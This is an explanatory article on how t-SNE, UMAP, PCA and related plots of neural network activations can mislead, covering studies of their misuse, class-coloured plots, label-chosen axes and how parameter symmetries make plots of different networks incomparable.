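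Low scores are weaker evidence than high ones. A dot deep inside a cluster may stay where it is under any small change, even if the plot greatly exaggerates how far that cluster is from the others. A high score is a good reason not to base an argument on a dot's position.

### How researchers use these plots

These checks are not difficult to run, but many researchers seem to give little thought even to their choice of method. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) searched visualisation journals and conferences for papers that used such plots to analyse data. They found 312 published since 2008 and kept 136 after screening. t-SNE appeared in 75 of these and UMAP in 31, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

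Jeon and colleagues then counted a use as misuse if the method did not preserve the structure needed for the task. Based on earlier experiments, they considered t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, and PCA and multidimensional scaling more suitable for judging distances between points or clusters, cluster density and class separation.

Most papers that looked for neighbours or clusters used a suitable method. Papers that compared distances or densities used a suitable method much less often, because many used t-SNE or UMAP. UMAP had the highest rate of misuse among the four main methods, but the rates for PCA and multidimensional scaling were also around 50%. The pattern was similar in papers published after widely read guides to t-SNE (2016) and UMAP (2019).

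These rates depend on which tasks Jeon and colleagues considered suitable for each method, and some of those judgements are open to dispute. They count outlier detection as a proper use of t-SNE because people did well at it in a user study, but Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE hid fraudulent transactions among ordinary ones. They also recommend PCA for judging how well classes separate, but in experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, a PCA plot completely mixed two classes that the network could tell apart. A plot misused in this sense is poor evidence for a paper's conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

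To find out why this happens, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use such plots in their work. Five had trouble choosing a final plot because the results varied so much with the settings, and three of those five didn't know how to choose the settings. Three used UMAP because they expected reviewers to criticise anything less familiar. Others followed the advice of colleagues, copied what they saw in papers or asked ChatGPT. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand until the plot was easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated groups, and four of them did so without understanding what the settings do.

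Of these habits, choosing a plot because it shows a clear gap most weakens the plot as evidence, since the gap then reflects the chooser's taste as well as the data. Twelve interviewees are too few to estimate how common this is, and six of them came from one university's online community and personal referrals. But readers can't tell from published papers how many plots the researchers discarded, so interviews are one of the few ways to learn about this habit.

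Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight experts on these methods, who all agreed that misuse persists despite the published warnings. Five blamed the excellent free software for t-SNE and UMAP, since other methods are harder to find and run. Two suspected that people prefer pictures with clear clusters.

The preprint of *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) somewhat reluctantly proposed letting software choose the method and settings. The final version is more cautious, because people who leave every choice to software may never learn to judge the result. It recommends that researchers first decide on the task, then choose a method and a measure of fidelity to match, adjust the settings to improve that measure, and finally look for places where the plot is still distorted. However, a measure no longer provides an independent check once researchers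 have tuned the plot to score well on it. Nylund and colleagues note that such measures have proved easy to manipulate, so it is better to tune on one measure and report others as well.

Visualisation researchers may not be typical. But *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, which shares an author with the Jeon study, found that misinterpretation was also common in fields that mostly use linear projections, particularly when researchers judged the plot by eye. So changing the method would solve only part of the problem.

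### Should researchers keep making these plots?

The best-known argument for giving up such plots comes from biology, where researchers routinely reduce measurements of thousands of genes per cell to two dimensions. In *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter argued that this inevitably distorts the data so badly that the plots are counterproductive even for exploration, and they recommended analyses that target specific hypotheses instead. To illustrate how arbitrary the plots are, they trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. On their measures of distances within and between cell types, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP.

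Lause, Berens and Kobak replied in 2024 that these measures were inadequate. They tested how well each plot preserves neighbours and cell types, and t-SNE and UMAP did better than the elephant. They accepted that the plots do not preserve distances in the full space. According to Jeon and colleagues, their results also show that t-SNE and UMAP are unsuitable for studying how clusters are arranged.

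The reply largely answers the elephant argument. If an elephant and a t-SNE plot get the same score, either they are equally bad or the measure doesn't detect the difference between them, and the neighbour measures show a difference. The elephant is still useful as a control, because before trusting a high score we can check that a plot with an obviously arbitrary shape scores worse on the same measure. The reply also doesn't justify reading distances from a plot, as Huan and colleagues did (using PCA rather than t-SNE) when they measured how far training had moved a language model.

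De Bodt, Kobak and colleagues defend the plots as tools for exploration, because a reader can see a whole dataset at once and may notice something nobody was looking for. In their own work, plots revealed clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts and a common precursor of two kinds of cell. Plots have also exposed duplicated samples and wrong labels. They add that clustering algorithms, which assign each point to a group and discard everything else, arguably distort the data even more but attract less criticism.

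These examples show that plots can lead to discoveries, but not how often plots mislead, because the review doesn't count the patterns that led to no discovery. The harm from a misleading plot can also be hard to undo, since readers tend to remember a striking picture whatever the caption says. Nylund and colleagues cite a project to sequence the genomes of a million US volunteers, which published a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. Critics objected that its neat clusters falsely implied that race is biologically determined.

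The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both accept that t-SNE and UMAP distort distances and that a cluster in a plot needs confirmation by other means. De Bodt and colleagues advise against running further calculations, such as clustering or classification, on the two plotted coordinates, and against basing a definitive claim about the data on a plot. If a plot plays a large part in a paper, they want the authors to report a measure of the plot's fidelity and the range of settings they tried. The two sides still disagree about whether looking at the plot first helps researchers find the right hypotheses or makes them too attached to the wrong ones.

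## What a plot coloured by class can and cannot show

Each dot's position comes from an activation vector, and its colour shows the label people gave that input. Readers judge whether the network separates the classes by how well the dots group by colour.

Even an undistorted plot can mislead here, because neat colours suggest three things at once:

- Each class forms a cluster.
- A flat boundary in the full space, the counterpart of a straight line on paper, has one class entirely on one side and another class entirely on the other. Such classes are linearly separable.
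- The network classifies the inputs correctly.

Each of these can be true when the other two are false.

### Clusters, separability and accuracy

A plot can show the full activation space of a layer with two units. Suppose class A fills a small disc around zero and class B lies on a wide ring around it. Class A is a tight cluster, but no straight line has all of A on one side and all of B on the other. If this is the last hidden layer, and the network classifies each point by which side of a line it falls on, the network must get some inputs wrong.

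Classes can be separable without forming clusters or being classified correctly. In the earlier example, the network's activations for cats and dogs varied widely in brightness and size, but the two classes differed by only 2 in a third direction. Two cats are typically about as far apart as a cat and a dog, so neither class is a cluster, yet a plane separates them perfectly. If the network's output depended on brightness instead of the third direction, the classes would be just as separable, but the network's accuracy would be at chance.

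Finally, a network can classify every point correctly even if no straight line separates the classes in one of its hidden layers. For example, class A could lie at two opposite corners of a square, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B at the other two. Each corner is then 2 away from both corners of the other class and 2.83 away from the other corner of its own. The next layer can have one unit that computes x + y and another that computes −(x + y), both replacing negative results with zero. Their outputs add up to 2 for class A and 0 for class B, so the network can tell the classes apart. The last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier can't have this arrangement if the network makes no mistakes. The classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of that layer's activations and picks the highest, so the points where two classes' scores tie form a flat boundary that separates those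 classes.

Classes in real data do not always form separate clusters. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023), in *Classes are not Clusters*, point out that one class can consist of several clusters, that several classes can share a cluster, and that separable classes can have no gap between them. They scored pairs of classes in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of ten kinds of clothing. The score is 1 if every image is closer to the average of its own class than to the average of the other, and 0 if only half of them are. Trousers and ankle boots scored 0.99, but pullovers and coats scored 0.45 and pullovers and shirts 0.37. A score of 0.37 means that nearly a third of the pullovers and shirts are closer to the wrong average. These scores describe the raw images, before any network has processed them, so we should expect a faithful plot of the images to mix the colours of pullovers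 with those of coats and shirts.

*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) contains an example with six labels but probably only three clusters, because three of the classes mix with each other and another two do the same. Someone who expected six clusters might blame the plot and change its settings until six appeared.

To avoid rewarding plots for this, Jeon and colleagues score every pair of classes twice, in the full space and in the plot. Label-Trustworthiness is 1 minus the average amount by which the plot lowers the scores, and Label-Continuity is 1 minus the average amount by which it raises them. If a plot showed pullovers and shirts at 0.9 instead of 0.37, it would raise that pair's score by 0.53. In one test, they kept a plot of six separate discs fixed and gradually pushed together the six 100-dimensional balls it was supposed to represent. The plot's silhouette score could not change,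 since it depends only on the plot, but Label-Continuity fell. How soon it fell depended on how they scored the pairs. With the score based on the nearest average, it fell only shortly before the balls coincided completely.

A single dot among dots of another colour is also ambiguous. *KG-Neighbor* (2026) notes that we can't tell from such a mismatch which class is correct. The label may be wrong, or reasonable people may disagree about how to label the input.

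A plot can show well-separated classes even when the network has made confident mistakes. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, plotted successive layers of a network that classified about 94% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. In the t-SNE plot of its final layer, the ten classes formed narrow, very well separated clusters. But the network had classified 88 of the 1,000 cats as dogs. Some of these cats sat at one end of the dog cluster, and Hoyt and Owen found that the network had misclassified them with high confidence. The final layer contains the network's answers, so its clusters group inputs that got the same answer, whether or not it was right.

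### Ten classes on a decagon

A classifier with ten classes produces ten probabilities that add up to 1. One way to plot them is to assign each class a corner of a regular decagon and put each input at the weighted average of the corners, with its probabilities as the weights. If the corners are 1 away from the centre, the position is

Σₖ pₖ (cos 36k°, sin 36k°),

where pₖ is the probability of class k, for k from 0 to 9. An input that certainly belongs to one class lands on that class's corner. One that is split evenly between two classes lands halfway between their corners, as Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) point out in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*.

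If those two corners are opposite each other, the point halfway between them is the centre of the decagon. An input with a probability of 0.1 for every class also lands at the centre, because the centre is the average of the ten corners, but these two inputs are 0.63 apart in the full ten-dimensional space. Inputs split evenly between any of the five pairs of opposite corners land there too, although those split between different pairs are 1 apart in the full space. For comparison, two inputs assigned to different classes with probability 1 are 1.41 apart.

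Dots away from the centre are also hard to interpret. An input with its probability split evenly between two neighbouring corners lands 0.95 from the centre. For corners two, three and four steps apart, the distance is 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. These inputs are all equally uncertain, but how uncertain they look depends on the order chosen for the classes around the decagon. If a dot is at the centre, we know that no class has a probability above 1/2, because the probability on one corner can only be balanced by at least as much on the others. We can't tell how many classes share the probability.

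The ambiguity arises because ten probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in nine independent directions, but the plot has only two. Three such probabilities vary in only two directions, so a triangle can show them exactly. Inputs whose probability is split between two classes lie on an edge, and inputs whose probability is split among all three lie inside.

### Confusions among shoes and tops

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger used triangular plots to study a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST. When the corners represented sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, most of the dots lay close to the edges, but few lay along the edge between sandals and boots. The network was therefore mainly confusing sandals with sneakers and sneakers with boots. When the corners represented pullovers, coats and shirts, the dots also filled the interior, which means the network was confusing all three classes for many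 of these inputs.

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger also plotted the three footwear classes with t-SNE and UMAP. t-SNE drew them as separate clusters, which hid the network's confusion between them, although the authors say a poorly chosen setting may be the cause. UMAP separated the three classes from the rest, but its plots did not show that the network confused all three at once early in training and confused them in pairs later.

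The comparison somewhat favours the triangles, because Li, Zhao and Scheidegger adjusted them by hand and already knew which classes to look at. The corners for the other seven classes must also lie somewhere in the plane, and if they are at the centre of the triangle, a bag that the network recognises with certainty lands where a three-way confusion would. Still, a different network's errors on the same collection fit their reading. Hoyt and Owen's network mistook 15 of 1,000 sandals for sneakers and only 2 for ankle boots, and 32 of 1,000 ankle boots for sneakers and 5 for sandals. A table of errors can't reveal three-way confusion, because it records only the class with the highest probability. Three-way confusion can be found without a plot by counting how many classes get a probability above, say, 10% for each input.

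After testing t-SNE on 94 labelled datasets, Jeon and colleagues reached the more favourable conclusion that it represents overlap between classes fairly well at any perplexity. In their plots of the Fashion-MNIST images, pullovers, coats and shirts overlapped at all five perplexities, from 4 to 1,024. t-SNE was much less reliable for classes that don't overlap, and it exaggerated the distance between them at intermediate perplexities. The footwear plot shows that it can also miss confusion between classes. Overlapping colours in a t-SNE plot are therefore better evidence of real overlap than a gap is of real separation.

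### Classes with different numbers of examples

PCA gives every row of the table the same weight, so a class with more rows has more influence on the axes. Suppose two tight classes are a distance D apart and one of them makes up a share p of the inputs. The variance along the line between them is

p(1 − p)D².

Suppose the means of two classes are a distance D apart. If the classes are equal in size, this separation adds D²/4 to the variance along the line between the means. If one class makes up 1% of the inputs, the separation adds about D²/101, roughly 25 times less, although the means are just as far apart. A plot of the directions with the most variance can therefore fail to show that the rare class is separate.

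The ten equidistant classes are again each concentrated at a single point, but now two of them have 1,000 examples each and the other eight have only 100 each. The first component separates the two large classes from each other, and the second separates both from the rest. The eight small classes all appear at the same point. The explained variance is 66%, up from 22% when all ten classes had the same number of examples. Someone who relied on this percentage would therefore prefer the plot that merges eight classes.

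Neighbour embeddings can make a small class look attached to a larger one only because it is small. If a class has ten examples, each example has only nine others in its class. With a perplexity of 30, t-SNE must then assign some of each example's neighbour probability to inputs from other classes, however far away they are. With 15 neighbours, UMAP links each example to at least six inputs from other classes.

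The simplest remedy is to sample the same number of inputs from each class before plotting. This discards data, so it helps to repeat the plot with several random samples and check whether it changes.

Plotting each class separately makes comparison harder. Suppose a researcher runs PCA separately on a language model's activation vectors for harmful and harmless requests, then puts the two plots side by side. Each plot has its own axes, and plotting software normally scales each one to fit its data, so the two clouds could look the same size even if the harmless requests were spread ten times as widely. With PCA, we can fix this by calculating one set of axes from both classes and giving both plots the same limits. That doesn't work for t-SNE and UMAP, which even out differences in spread in a joint plot too.

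### Axes chosen with the labels

PCA ignores the labels, so it can leave out the direction that separates two classes. We can instead use the labels to choose the axes, for example by training a linear classifier and plotting each input's score. But a layer usually has so many units that the classifier can separate almost any two groups of inputs.

Suppose we have 100 inputs and a layer of 768 units, and we label each input +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Let X be the table of activations and y the column of random labels. We want weights w such that

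Xw = y.

Finding w means solving 100 equations with 768 unknowns. A solution exists whenever no row of X is a weighted sum of the others, which is normally the case for 100 different inputs. If we use w as an axis, every input lands exactly at its label, +1 or −1. The plot then shows a perfect gap between two classes that don't exist, and the same is possible for any of the 2^100 ways to label the inputs.

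Adding inputs only gradually makes a random labelling less likely to be separable. If the weighted sum can include a constant, any labelling of up to 769 points in general position is separable in 768 dimensions. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that with twice as many points (1,538), a random labelling still has an even chance of being separable.

We can avoid this problem by choosing the axes with one part of the data and plotting only the rest. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the two colours will then mix, while a real difference between the classes should still appear. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels shows how large a gap arises by chance.

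Hoyt and Owen trained a linear classifier on the activations of 10,000 training images at each of 15 layers of their CIFAR-10 network. By layer 18, the classifier got every training image right, but its accuracy on test images kept rising until layer 30. Someone who plotted only training images along the classifier's axes would conclude that the network had finished separating the classes well before it had. The t-SNE plot of layer 18 gives the opposite impression because it shows no separate clouds.

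Held-out inputs should also be ones that the network itself did not see in training. The network learned from the labels of its training images, so a plot can make those images look too well separated even if its axes ignore labels. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger viewed CIFAR-10 training and test images in the same way and found that the colours were more mixed among the test images.

### One axis for each class

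Hoyt and Owen devised a method that uses labels less heavily. For each class, they run PCA on the images of that class alone and keep the first component. They choose the direction of this axis so that the class's average position along it is higher than the whole dataset's. A plot of cars against trucks then shows every image's position along the car axis and the truck axis.

Plots with class-specific axes showed differences that ordinary PCA concealed. When the axes were calculated from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, planes, cars, ships and trucks overlapped heavily. With class-specific axes, cars and trucks were almost indistinguishable in the early layers because their axes were nearly parallel. The axes were nearly perpendicular by layer 18, and the two classes had begun to separate meaningfully by layer 30. Trucks tended to have positive positions on the car axis at layer 30 and negative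 ones by layer 46, as if the network now represented them as the opposite of cars.

The axis follows the direction in which a class itself varies most, rather than the direction that best separates two classes, so the method is less likely to find a gap in random labels. But it can also miss a real gap, because two classes may differ in a direction in which neither varies much. The plot can also exaggerate distances, because the axes are generally not at right angles. When they are nearly parallel, both show almost the same difference, and two points can look up to 1.41 times as far apart as they are.

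In a ResNet-50 trained on Fashion-MNIST, t-SNE showed bags, a single class, as two widely separated clusters in the layers up to layer 49. One cluster consisted of purses with a handle well above the bag, and the other of clutches, which have no strap, and satchels, whose strap lies close to the bag. The clusters had joined by about layer 91 and seemed to have merged by layer 163 or 173. The network still classified 983 of the 1,000 test bags correctly. Its training rewarded it for recognising bags, not for telling purses from clutches.

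We can't conclude from the merged cluster that the network has lost the distinction. On the class-specific bag axis, the two groups were still faintly visible in the last layer Hoyt and Owen examined, and the images at its two ends clearly showed different kinds of bag. A better check would be to train a linear classifier to tell purses from clutches and test it on new images. The sandal axis showed separate groups of flat and high-heeled sandals in the middle layers, but t-SNE had not drawn them as two clusters, so anyone who looked only at the t-SNE plots would have concluded that bags have subgroups and sandals don't.

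### Measuring classes in the full space

To compare classes fairly, we can calculate the same quantity for each class from the original activation vectors, using the same number of inputs per class. Several such quantities exist, and they measure different properties.

The simplest compares the distance between two class averages with the spread around them:

‖μ_A − μ_B‖ / √((s_A² + s_B²)/2),

where μ is the average activation vector of a class and s² is the average squared distance of its members from that average. A value well above 1 means that the averages are far apart compared with the spread. But the measure treats each class as a single round cloud. The average of the bags may lie in the empty space between purses and clutches, where there are no bags at all. For the cats and dogs that differ by 2 in a direction of their own, the measure is 2/√150, or 0.16, although a plane separates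 them perfectly.

*A Distance-based Separability Measure for Internal Cluster Validation* (2021) proposes an index that compares all the distances within classes with all the distances between them. The index is close to 0 if the two sets of distances have nearly the same distribution, and the paper interprets a low value as a sign that the classes are difficult to separate. That inference fails for the cats and dogs, where a typical distance is 17.3 within a class and 17.4 between classes. According to Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues in *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets*, scores like the silhouette can compare different labellings of one dataset but are not designed to compare datasets. This limitation matters when we compare layers or networks.

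A linear classifier tested on held-out inputs measures separability directly, and it would classify the cats and dogs correctly. We should report its accuracy for each class, because if 99% of the inputs belong to one class, a classifier that always chooses that class is right 99% of the time. A linear classifier can't separate some arrangements. If each of two classes occupies opposite corners of a square, for example, it gets at most three of the four corners right. It also reaches 100% accuracy whether the gap between classes is narrow or wide, so its accuracy can't show which separable classes are farther apart. Accuracy also depends on the number of training examples, and the classifier may find information that the network itself never uses.

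We could compare the variety in a network's representations of dogs and trucks by estimating the intrinsic dimension of each class, which is its number of independent local directions. People often try to judge this variety from the size of a cluster, but intrinsic dimension does not measure spread. Magnifying a class tenfold multiplies the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours by ten, so the TwoNN estimate, which uses only the ratio of these distances, stays the same. Intrinsic dimension also doesn't show where a class lies, so two classes with the same estimate may coincide or be far apart. The usual estimators fall further below the true value as the dimension rises, so they probably also understate the difference between a simple class and a complex one.

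Persistent homology describes the shape of a class. For a given distance t, we link every two points that are at most t apart and fill in a triangle whenever all three of its corners are linked. As t grows, separate pieces join up, and loops appear and later fill in. Persistent homology records the values of t at which each piece or loop appears and disappears, and it can also track hollow spaces. For example, the four corners of a square with sides of length 1 are separate pieces until t reaches 1, when they join into a single piece with a loop around the edge. The loop disappears when t reaches about 1.41, because the diagonals link up and the triangles fill in. In a layer where the bags form two clusters, two large pieces would stay separate over a wide range of t.

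Ballester and colleagues found more topological studies of hidden and output units than of any other aspect of neural networks (*Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, 2023). One approach is the activation landscape, which Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik introduced in 2021 and calculated for each layer of a network. For a loop that appears at b and disappears at d, we draw a tent-shaped curve that rises from zero at b to a height of (d − b)/2 halfway and returns to zero at d. The landscape's top curve follows the highest tent at each point, its next curve the second highest, and so on. Landscapes are ordinary functions, so we can average them over several random samples of a class and subtract one class's average from another's. This would be difficult with the original lists of appearances and disappearances because their lengths can differ between samples.

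Persistent homology ignores location, as intrinsic dimension does, so two classes that differ only in location get the same landscape. But it depends on scale, and magnifying a class tenfold makes its features last ten times as long. We therefore have to decide whether to rescale the classes first, although rescaling would remove any real difference in spread. A single remote outlier also adds a piece that stays separate for a long time. The method takes a lot of computation, because even 1,000 points form about 166 million possible triangles. Researchers therefore often have to use small samples, in which a sparse part of a class can look like a gap.

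## Why two networks' plots share no axes

Two classes from the same layer can share a set of axes because the same units produce the numbers for every input. But unit 5 of one network has no particular relation to unit 5 of another, even if both networks have the same design and learned from the same data. A distance of 10 in one network may also mean no more than a distance of 1 in the other. Both are true because we can change a hidden layer in many ways without changing any of the network's outputs.

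### Symmetries of a hidden layer

Researchers call a change to a layer's coordinates a symmetry if the network's outputs stay the same once we adjust the next layer to match. The simplest symmetry is reordering the units. If we swap two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same products in a different order. A layer of d units has d! possible orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten units. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that reordering preserves the outputs whatever function the units apply to their sums.

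Scaling depends on that function. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. For any positive number c,

max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z).

We can multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant by any positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c, and the next layer receives the same input as before. Each unit can have its own c. Units that use the S-shaped function tanh can't be rescaled this way, but because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can flip the signs of such a unit's constant and all its incoming and outgoing weights without changing the next layer's input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list these cases and several others.

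Some stretches of a network are linear, with nothing but two tables of weights, W₁ and W₂, one after the other. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x,

so the activations W₁x can become QW₁x with no effect on what follows. Q may rotate the activations, and it may also stretch or shear them. Zhao and colleagues describe the same freedom in attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on the others. Attention multiplies a "query" vector by a "key" vector, so an opposite change to the keys cancels any invertible change to the queries.

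In general, rotating a ReLU layer's sums does not produce a rotated version of its outputs. If a layer's two sums are (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0), which has length 1. If we first rotate the sums by a quarter turn to (1, 1), ReLU leaves them unchanged, with length 1.41. Rotation preserves length, so no rotation can turn one result into the other. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, speculate that this may justify the common practice of studying individual ReLU units instead of arbitrary mixtures of them.

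We can rotate the activations between a language model's blocks, where researchers often record them, without changing the model's output. *QuaRot* (2024) explains how to build the rotation into the weights that produce these vectors and the reverse rotation into the weights that receive them. This works in the many models that apply RMSNorm there, because RMSNorm rescales each vector according to its length, which a rotation doesn't change. Other models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average over all units and so treats one direction differently. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite such a model in RMSNorm form before rotating it.

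Networks with different numbers of units can also compute the same function. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) add hidden units either by inserting a unit whose outgoing weights are zero, whatever its incoming weights, or by duplicating an existing unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. In transformers, the rotation between blocks can also move the vectors into a wider space, according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025).

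### Rescaling one unit

Suppose a layer has two ReLU units, and the network is given four equally common kinds of photograph: animals indoors, animals outdoors, vehicles indoors and vehicles outdoors. Unit 1's activation is 4 for animals and 0 for vehicles. Unit 2's activation is 2 outdoors and 0 indoors. The units vary independently, with variances of 4 and 1, so PCA's first component is unit 1, with 80% of the variance. The network's output is 3 times unit 1 plus 5 times unit 2.

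If we multiply unit 2's incoming weights and constant by ten and reduce its outgoing weight from 5 to 0.5, its activations become 20 and 0, with a variance of 100. The first component is now unit 2, which has 100/104, or 96%, of the variance.

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Variances of units 1 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 100 |
| First component | Animal or vehicle (80%) | Outdoors or indoors (96%) |
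| Distance from outdoor to indoor animals | 2 | 20 |
| Distance from outdoor animals to outdoor vehicles | 4 | 4 |
| Output for an outdoor animal | 22 | 22 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, but someone comparing their PCA plots would conclude that one mainly distinguishes animals from vehicles and the other outdoors from indoors. The group nearest to the outdoor animals also differs. It is the indoor animals in the first network and the outdoor vehicles in the second, so t-SNE and UMAP may arrange the groups differently too.

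With more units, rescaling can change which units the plot leaves out. If the layer had a third independent unit with a variance of 2, the original plot would show units 1 and 3, and the rescaled plot would show units 2 and 1.

### Which plots stay the same

*Visualizing Representations* (2015), a blog post about plots of hidden layers, notes that two networks may differ only because units have switched places or the representation has been rotated or flipped. These changes preserve the distances between points, so the post proposes comparing networks by those distances. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP plots depend only on the distances, so these changes don't affect them either. But scaling a ReLU unit does change the distances, as the example shows, and so do most of the invertible maps that a linear stretch of the network allows.

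We can cancel the scaling by dividing each column of the table by its standard deviation, because multiplying a unit by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, likewise assumes normalised columns when it adapts a measure of similarity to ReLU networks. But once the columns are divided, rotating the layer can change the plot. In the earlier layer of 4,096 units, two large units held 83% of the variance, and dividing the columns ends their dominance. If we first rotate the layer so that each old unit is spread evenly over all the new ones, however, every new unit has the same variance. Dividing then scales all columns equally, and two directions still hold 83% of the variance.

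In the table below, "same" means that PCA, t-SNE and UMAP can produce the same plots as before, and "different" means that the plots generally change.

| Change to the layer | Raw activations | Columns divided by their standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | Same | Same |
| Flipping the sign of a tanh unit | Same | Same |
| Rotating the layer, where possible | Same | Different |
| Scaling a ReLU unit | Different | Same |
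| Stretching or shearing a linear stretch | Different | Different |
| Adding idle or duplicate units | Different | Different |

A plot of two hand-picked units fails even the first row, since the same two columns may hold other units in another network.

Whitening rescales the data until every direction has the same variance, which cancels every invertible map. But PCA then has no direction of greatest variance to find. If there are fewer inputs than units, say 2,000 images and 4,096 units, whitening normally makes all the points equally far apart, so there is no structure left to plot.

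### How much trained networks differ

Scaling symmetries may matter less in networks that come out of ordinary training, because many training methods penalise large weights, which discourages lopsided scaling. If a unit's incoming and outgoing weights each have length 1, their squared lengths add up to 2. If we multiply the incoming weights by ten and divide the outgoing weights by ten, the sum rises to 100.01.

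*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about networks with one hidden layer. It considers all the versions of a ReLU network that its symmetries connect, including wider ones. Under certain conditions, the versions with the smallest sum of squared weights all have the same inner products between activation vectors, and therefore the same distances. If training always ended at such a minimum, scaling and extra units would be a much smaller problem.

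Without that constraint, the activations can be changed a great deal. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then altered it until the activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. These elephants are in the activations themselves, so even a perfect plot would show them, unlike Chari and Pachter's elephant, which came from the plotting method. In other tests, Braun and colleagues used only exact symmetries. The altered networks had the same test error as the originals, but most of them got worse faster when noise was added to the weights. We therefore can't identify which version of a network we are looking at from its test accuracy alone.

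Theiss and colleagues also found that the more units a network has, the more its activations can vary without changing its function. They compared the pattern of inner products between the activations for different inputs with an arbitrary reference pattern. For a typical set of 100 images with at least 99 pixels each, adding 4,949 hidden units to the smallest version of a ReLU network is enough to bring the correlation between the two patterns arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 while keeping the function the same. In their smallest example, ordinary training from random starting weights produced six different two-unit networks for "exclusive or", the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks fell into two families with nearly uncorrelated patterns. The two families compute different functions on inputs other than the task's four, so they are not just rescaled copies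 of each other.

Conversely, two networks that compute different functions can have highly correlated patterns, so matching plots do not prove that the networks work in the same way.

These results show what is possible in small networks, but not how far apart two typical language models are. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) rotated the representations of many trained networks to match each other and found a lot in common, which suggests that much of the visible difference was arbitrary. Copies of one model are a special case because they start from the same weights. The units in the versions of Qwen3-14B that Huan and colleagues compared, for example, probably still correspond, so all the versions could be plotted on one set of axes.

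### What the plotting method adds

Even if two layers had identical units, separate plots might not match. In PCA, if w is an eigenvector, so is −w, and the program's choice between them is arbitrary. A two-dimensional plot therefore has four equally valid versions, depending on which axes are flipped, and a cluster on the left of one plot may be on the right of the next.

When principal components have nearly equal variance, a tiny change in the data can change their directions greatly. Suppose two units both have a variance of 10 and a correlation of 1%. The first component then lies halfway between them, at 45°. If the correlation is −1% instead, the first component lies at −45°, where the second component was before. If the plot shows both components, this only rotates it. But if the second and third components have nearly equal variance, a tiny difference between two networks can replace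 one axis of a two-dimensional plot with another. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* notes that components normally have nearly equal variance in a classifier's final layer when the classes are equally common.

t-SNE and UMAP add their random starts. They also bend the original axes. As Cantareira, Etemad and Paulovich (2020), in *Exploring Neural Network Hidden Layer Activity Using Vector Fields*, explain, these methods don't turn the axes of the full space into straight lines on the page, so we can't treat a direction on one plot as equivalent to a direction on another.

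Each dot's position in a t-SNE or UMAP plot depends on all the other points, so a change in one class can move every dot. PCA's axes also depend on the whole dataset, but we can calculate them once and then plot new data on the same axes.

### Following one network through training

The effect of the plotting method is clearest when we plot one network at successive stages of training. Its units keep their places as it trains, so every plot can use the same axes. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger did this for small networks with the Grand Tour, a method Asimov introduced in 1985.

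The Grand Tour is an animation. It slowly rotates the points around the origin in the full space, and each frame shows two coordinates of the rotated points:

y(t) = x R(t) A,

where x is a point, R(t) is a rotation that changes smoothly with time, and A keeps the first two coordinates. Every frame is thus a linear projection, and a long enough tour comes close to every possible view. This resolves some of the ambiguities of a single picture. For example, inputs that share the centre of the decagon plot although their probabilities differ come apart as the view turns. Users can also stop the animation and drag the corner for any class to a new place.

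Li, Zhao and Scheidegger judge plots by data-visual correspondence, their principle that a change in the picture should match the size of the change in the data. A fixed linear projection can't exaggerate a change, and changing one activation vector moves no other vector's dot. But the projection can hide a large change perpendicular to the page, so a fixed view only partly satisfies the principle, and the rotation has to reveal those changes.

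The main example is a network that learned MNIST over 99 epochs, or passes through the training data. Its average error fell steadily except around epochs 14 and 21, where it levelled off and then dropped again. The errors for each digit showed that these drops came from the network learning to recognise 1s at epoch 14 and 7s at epoch 21. It had learned the other eight digits early on.

This is easy to see in a fixed linear view of the ten output probabilities. All the dots start near the centre because the untrained network gives every digit about the same probability. Most of them then move to the corners for their digits. The 1s reach their corner at epoch 14 and the 7s reach theirs at epoch 21.

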